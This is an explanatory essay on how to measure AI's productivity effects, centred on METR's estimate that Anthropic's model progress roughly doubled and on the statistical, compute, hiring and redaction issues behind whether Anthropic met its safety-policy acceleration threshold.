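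If researchers give everybody the same task, participants cannot withhold tasks, but the results answer only a narrow question about that task. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests avoiding refusal by finding tasks that people completed and timed before AI, then asking people today to do them with AI. The researchers would have to make sure the tasks were not in the models' training data. Such records are going out of date, and AI can now do many of the old tasks alone, so timing those tasks would mostly measure the AI rather than a person working with it.

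Paying people to give up AI measures how much they value it. The post proposes letting participants choose between doing a task with the newest model and doing it with an older model for more money. Someone who turns down an extra $200 may expect to get less done with the older model, or may just enjoy the work more with the newest one, so the amount is not an estimate of productivity.

When people refuse to work without AI, randomly assigned payments could serve as an instrument for giving it up. Suppose a firm offers a random half of its staff $100 to go without AI for a week and the other half $500, and 20% of the first group and 60% of the second accept. Dividing the difference in average output between the two halves by the 40-point difference in acceptance gives the effect of losing AI on people who would give it up for $500 but not for $100. This assumes that the money itself does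 not change how hard or fast anyone works. The method cannot measure the effect on people who would refuse any offer, and they may be the ones who gain most from AI.

Researchers can also take AI away from the same people and then give it back. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* invites volunteers to take part for about two weeks. Their access goes from normal to a block they can bypass, then to a full block, then back to normal. They answer questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times for thinking tasks. This design shows what happens when people who are used to AI lose it, though few heavy users may volunteer.

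### Studies in which everyone keeps AI

Refusal matters much less if nobody has to stop using AI. A firm can give everyone access and randomly choose who gets extra training or reminders, as the UK government's guidance suggests. Suppose reminders raise the share of support chats where staff use an assistant from 20% to 30%, and output rises by 1%. Dividing 1% by the 10-point increase gives an effect of about 10% in the extra chats. A manager can use this estimate to decide whether to promote the assistant more, but it doesn't measure the assistant's effect in the 20% of chats where staff already used it.

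Random assignment is necessary here because people who choose to use an assistant more may be stronger or weaker workers to begin with. At the software company with the doubling target, early adopters were ahead of their colleagues. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, heavier users tended to have less experience, lower customer ratings and longer chats before they had the assistant. Comparing heavy and light users there would make the assistant look worse than it was.

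The encouragement should not be a usage target. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a firm that required its staff to submit 200 AI queries. Among employees who used AI at all, 12% submitted exactly 200, and 95% submitted no more than 220. If half of the extra use in the support example were padding to meet a target, real use would rise by 5 points, and the effect in chats with real use would be 20% instead of 10%.

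Comparing a better assistant with a worse one shows whether an upgrade is worth paying for, which is the question most firms now face. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

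*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used the same idea on a larger scale. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with one of 13 models, and each year of progress in the models cut the time by 8%. METR's result amounts to a 45% cut from a single upgrade. The tasks and models differed so much between the two studies that neither number is a safe forecast for another workplace. In Merali's experiment, gains were larger on analytical tasks than on tasks that required the AI to operate other tools.

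Researchers can use natural experiments to make the same comparison without needing anyone to agree to it. When the US government suspended access to Fable 5, Hua could follow its users because they still had Opus 4.8 and kept working. They opened 4.8 pull requests per day before Fable 5 was released, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. The rate of pull requests did not visibly slow when they lost the better model, although Hua had no reliable control group for this count.

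A firm can work out the total effect of AI by multiplying the gains from successive upgrades only if people keep doing the same tasks. For example, if the first assistant cut the time for a task by 20% and its successor cut the remaining time by 25%, the total saving would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%. But tasks change. According to *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, engineers used to spend a lot of time building basic parts of web pages by hand, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work and they moved on to other things. Comparing two later models on engineers' current tasks would leave out that saving. It could also exaggerate the newer model's gain, because AI companies train their next models on the kinds of work that engineers are paid for today.

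## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Nearly all researchers at the companies that build AI models now use AI, so too few non-users remain to show how fast the research would have gone without it. Anthropic still has to estimate the speed-up, because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

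An estimate of 1.7 would leave Anthropic below the threshold, and one of 2.1 could put it above. An underestimate could leave the company relying on precautions meant for slower progress. Companies also have reasons to prefer one answer to another, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public has learned about AI's risks mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it let METR study the speedup from inside the company.

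### METR's estimate

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

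METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

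METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. A doubling mostly due to AI would meet the policy's threshold under Cotra's summary, but a stricter reader could require a doubling from AI alone.

METR's comparison also differs from the policy's in two ways. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR used the rate over a 19-month period. If progress was faster during part of that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. The policy also covers overall progress, while benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

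### A trend break in one company

The estimate is an interrupted time series with a break in October 2025. In the notation of segmented regression, the reported ratio is

(β₁ + β₃) / β₁,

where β₁ is the earlier trend and β₃ is the change in it. Because the earlier trend is the denominator, a mistake about 2024 matters as much as a mistake about 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user who redrew METR's chart, puts the current trend at about 29 index points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies about 15 points a year before the break. If the true earlier trend was 20, the ratio would be 1.45.

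When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. It offers two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its rivals' scores would be misleading.

The break date is also open to question because Anthropic's staff took up AI gradually. Kwa notes that they merged 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in the baseline years, then 5.8 times as much in the next quarter and 8 times as much in the one after. An effect that followed this pattern would bend the line gradually over several quarters. Anyone choosing a break date in autumn 2026 could also already see that Anthropic's public scores had turned upwards in late 2025. Placing the break where the line appears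 to turn tends to exaggerate the change, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that choice.

A different shape gives a different answer. dprkay suspects that much of the gain was a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and refitted the chart to allow for one:

| How the trend is drawn | Current rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
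| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope from then on | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, dprkay thinks that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones with the same dates. If so, they add less evidence than two independent models would.

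The projection also assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. A trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another, as with support tickets counted in numbers or percentages. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (models already get most questions right), which would hide some recent progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the same problem with METR's tests of public models.

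### Other developers as a comparison

A comparison series could show whether something other than AI assistance sped up the whole industry, but every obvious candidate is contaminated. For example, OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents, so subtracting their acceleration from Anthropic's would remove part of the effect. There are also very few comparable companies, and with four rivals, a placebo test could not give a p-value below 0.2.

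In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still in use in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, training them on a large scale to work through problems step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the acceleration. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate in 2024, and their rate of increase doubled about a year later. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether the same training advance, reaching Anthropic later, caused the 2025 break.

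Like a placebo test that finds an effect, this shows that a developer's trend can double without much help from AI. It is a strong objection to reading the 1.9 by itself as AI's effect, but a weaker one to METR's 80%, which rests partly on internal company evidence that outsiders cannot see.

### Compute, hiring and what Anthropic redacted

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes the most obvious rival cause, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more of this experimental compute. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

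software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do, and the company also doubles their experimental compute relative to its earlier path. Progress then doubles, but AI alone would have multiplied it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI therefore explains 46% of the increase, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The result depends on how much compute Anthropic added. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

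Hiring is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR looked at headcount, and by dprkay's count two of the eleven researchers it quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published text. METR thinks that non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI is the main cause now. If progress stayed at 1.9 times the old rate throughout, those other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. dprkay instead guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2, which wouldn't require such a coincidence.

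Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without it, readers can partly check the 1.9 figure and must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

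### Working upwards from the researchers

A separate approach estimates how much faster individual researchers have become, then works out what that implies for the company. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in labour. Suppose training compute and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while compute still adds 1, methods must contribute 3. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding new methods, tripling the contribution from methods with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates that labour must grow to four to nine times its current level, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

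Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close. But staff estimates are a poor check. Earlier Anthropic surveys gave a median of 2 times among heavy users, according to a system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) quoted by the forum user wunan, and 4 times in March 2026. The rise could reflect better models, growing enthusiasm or both.

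In May 2026, METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own research had also shown that people calibrate such answers badly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. People in METR's survey of technical workers reported much larger gains in speed than in value, which suggests a further problem with such surveys.

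Kwa, also at METR, avoids asking anyone and starts from the eightfold rise in code, which also appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, and that each took half of their time before AI:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by √8, or 2.83 times.

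The estimated total gain changes little with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers move the time they save on coding to other work, so an eightfold rise in code means that each hour of coding has become about 23 times as productive, and the total gain is 2.75 times. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, each hour needs to be only about four times as productive, and the total gain is 3.07 times. Assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers the total gain to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

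Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The largest weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a finished task when they could use AI. Applying that correction to Anthropic puts the researchers' gain between 1.84 and 2.08, so it may not exceed 2. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, so wordier code can't explain most of the growth since then. Staff may also write code that adds little to the research because writing it has become easy or fun. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the extra pull requests at Chen and Stratton's 718 firms did not measurably increase finished work. But Kwa also assumes no gain outside coding, which probably makes the estimate too low.

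Kwa's figure of 2.5 and METR's doubling are hard to reconcile under Cotra's model. In the version with equal contributions, labour that is 2.5 times as productive makes methods improve 1.58 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to double, researchers must have become several times faster between spring and autumn, or gained a great deal outside coding. Otherwise, either the model is wrong or something besides AI caused much of the doubling. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research progress doubles with only a 3.5-fold gain in labour, but that formula leaves out the separate contribution of training compute. Nobody has measured the exponents in either formula well enough to choose between them.

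### Anthropic's changing position

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described AI's contribution as well short of a sustained doubling, with the gains concentrated more in engineering than in research judgement. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

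A central estimate just below 2 with a wide margin of error is consistent with a true value on either side of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. It may also be sensible, because waiting for a clear trend would mean acting months late. But outsiders can check even less when a decision rests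 on a forecast, and the forecasts METR saw are among the material it could not publish.

### What a stronger study would need

Giving each new model to a random half of the teams a few weeks early would work for research teams as well as support teams. Anthropic releases several models a year, so it could pool the results. In METR's fixed-task trial, people using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6, which suggests that some upgrades are large enough to detect. The study should measure how much computing power a team's new method saves for the same performance, rather than lines of code, and people who don't know which model the team used should confirm the savings.

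The company could randomise extra experimental compute in the same study:

| | Usual compute | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Group A | Group B |
| New model | Group C | Group D |

Comparing C with A gives the effect of a better model, and comparing B with A gives the effect of compute. Group D shows whether the two together add more than each does separately. Cotra, Kwa and Tadepalli have to assume these quantities.

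Such a trial would still miss benefits that every team shares. If an early team finds a better training method, the whole company uses it, and all teams' work ends up in the same few models. Evaluators therefore still need the company-wide trend, but they could make it more convincing by fixing the baseline, break date and shape of the curve before they see the next model's scores. They could also set aside new, harder benchmarks that developers have not trained towards, and record headcount, experimental compute and AI use every month from the start.

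Confidentiality limits how much of this a company will publish. Anthropic could show regulators or auditors the full evidence without showing it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress demand the unredacted report. Someone other than METR could then check whether the redacted evidence supports its 80%.
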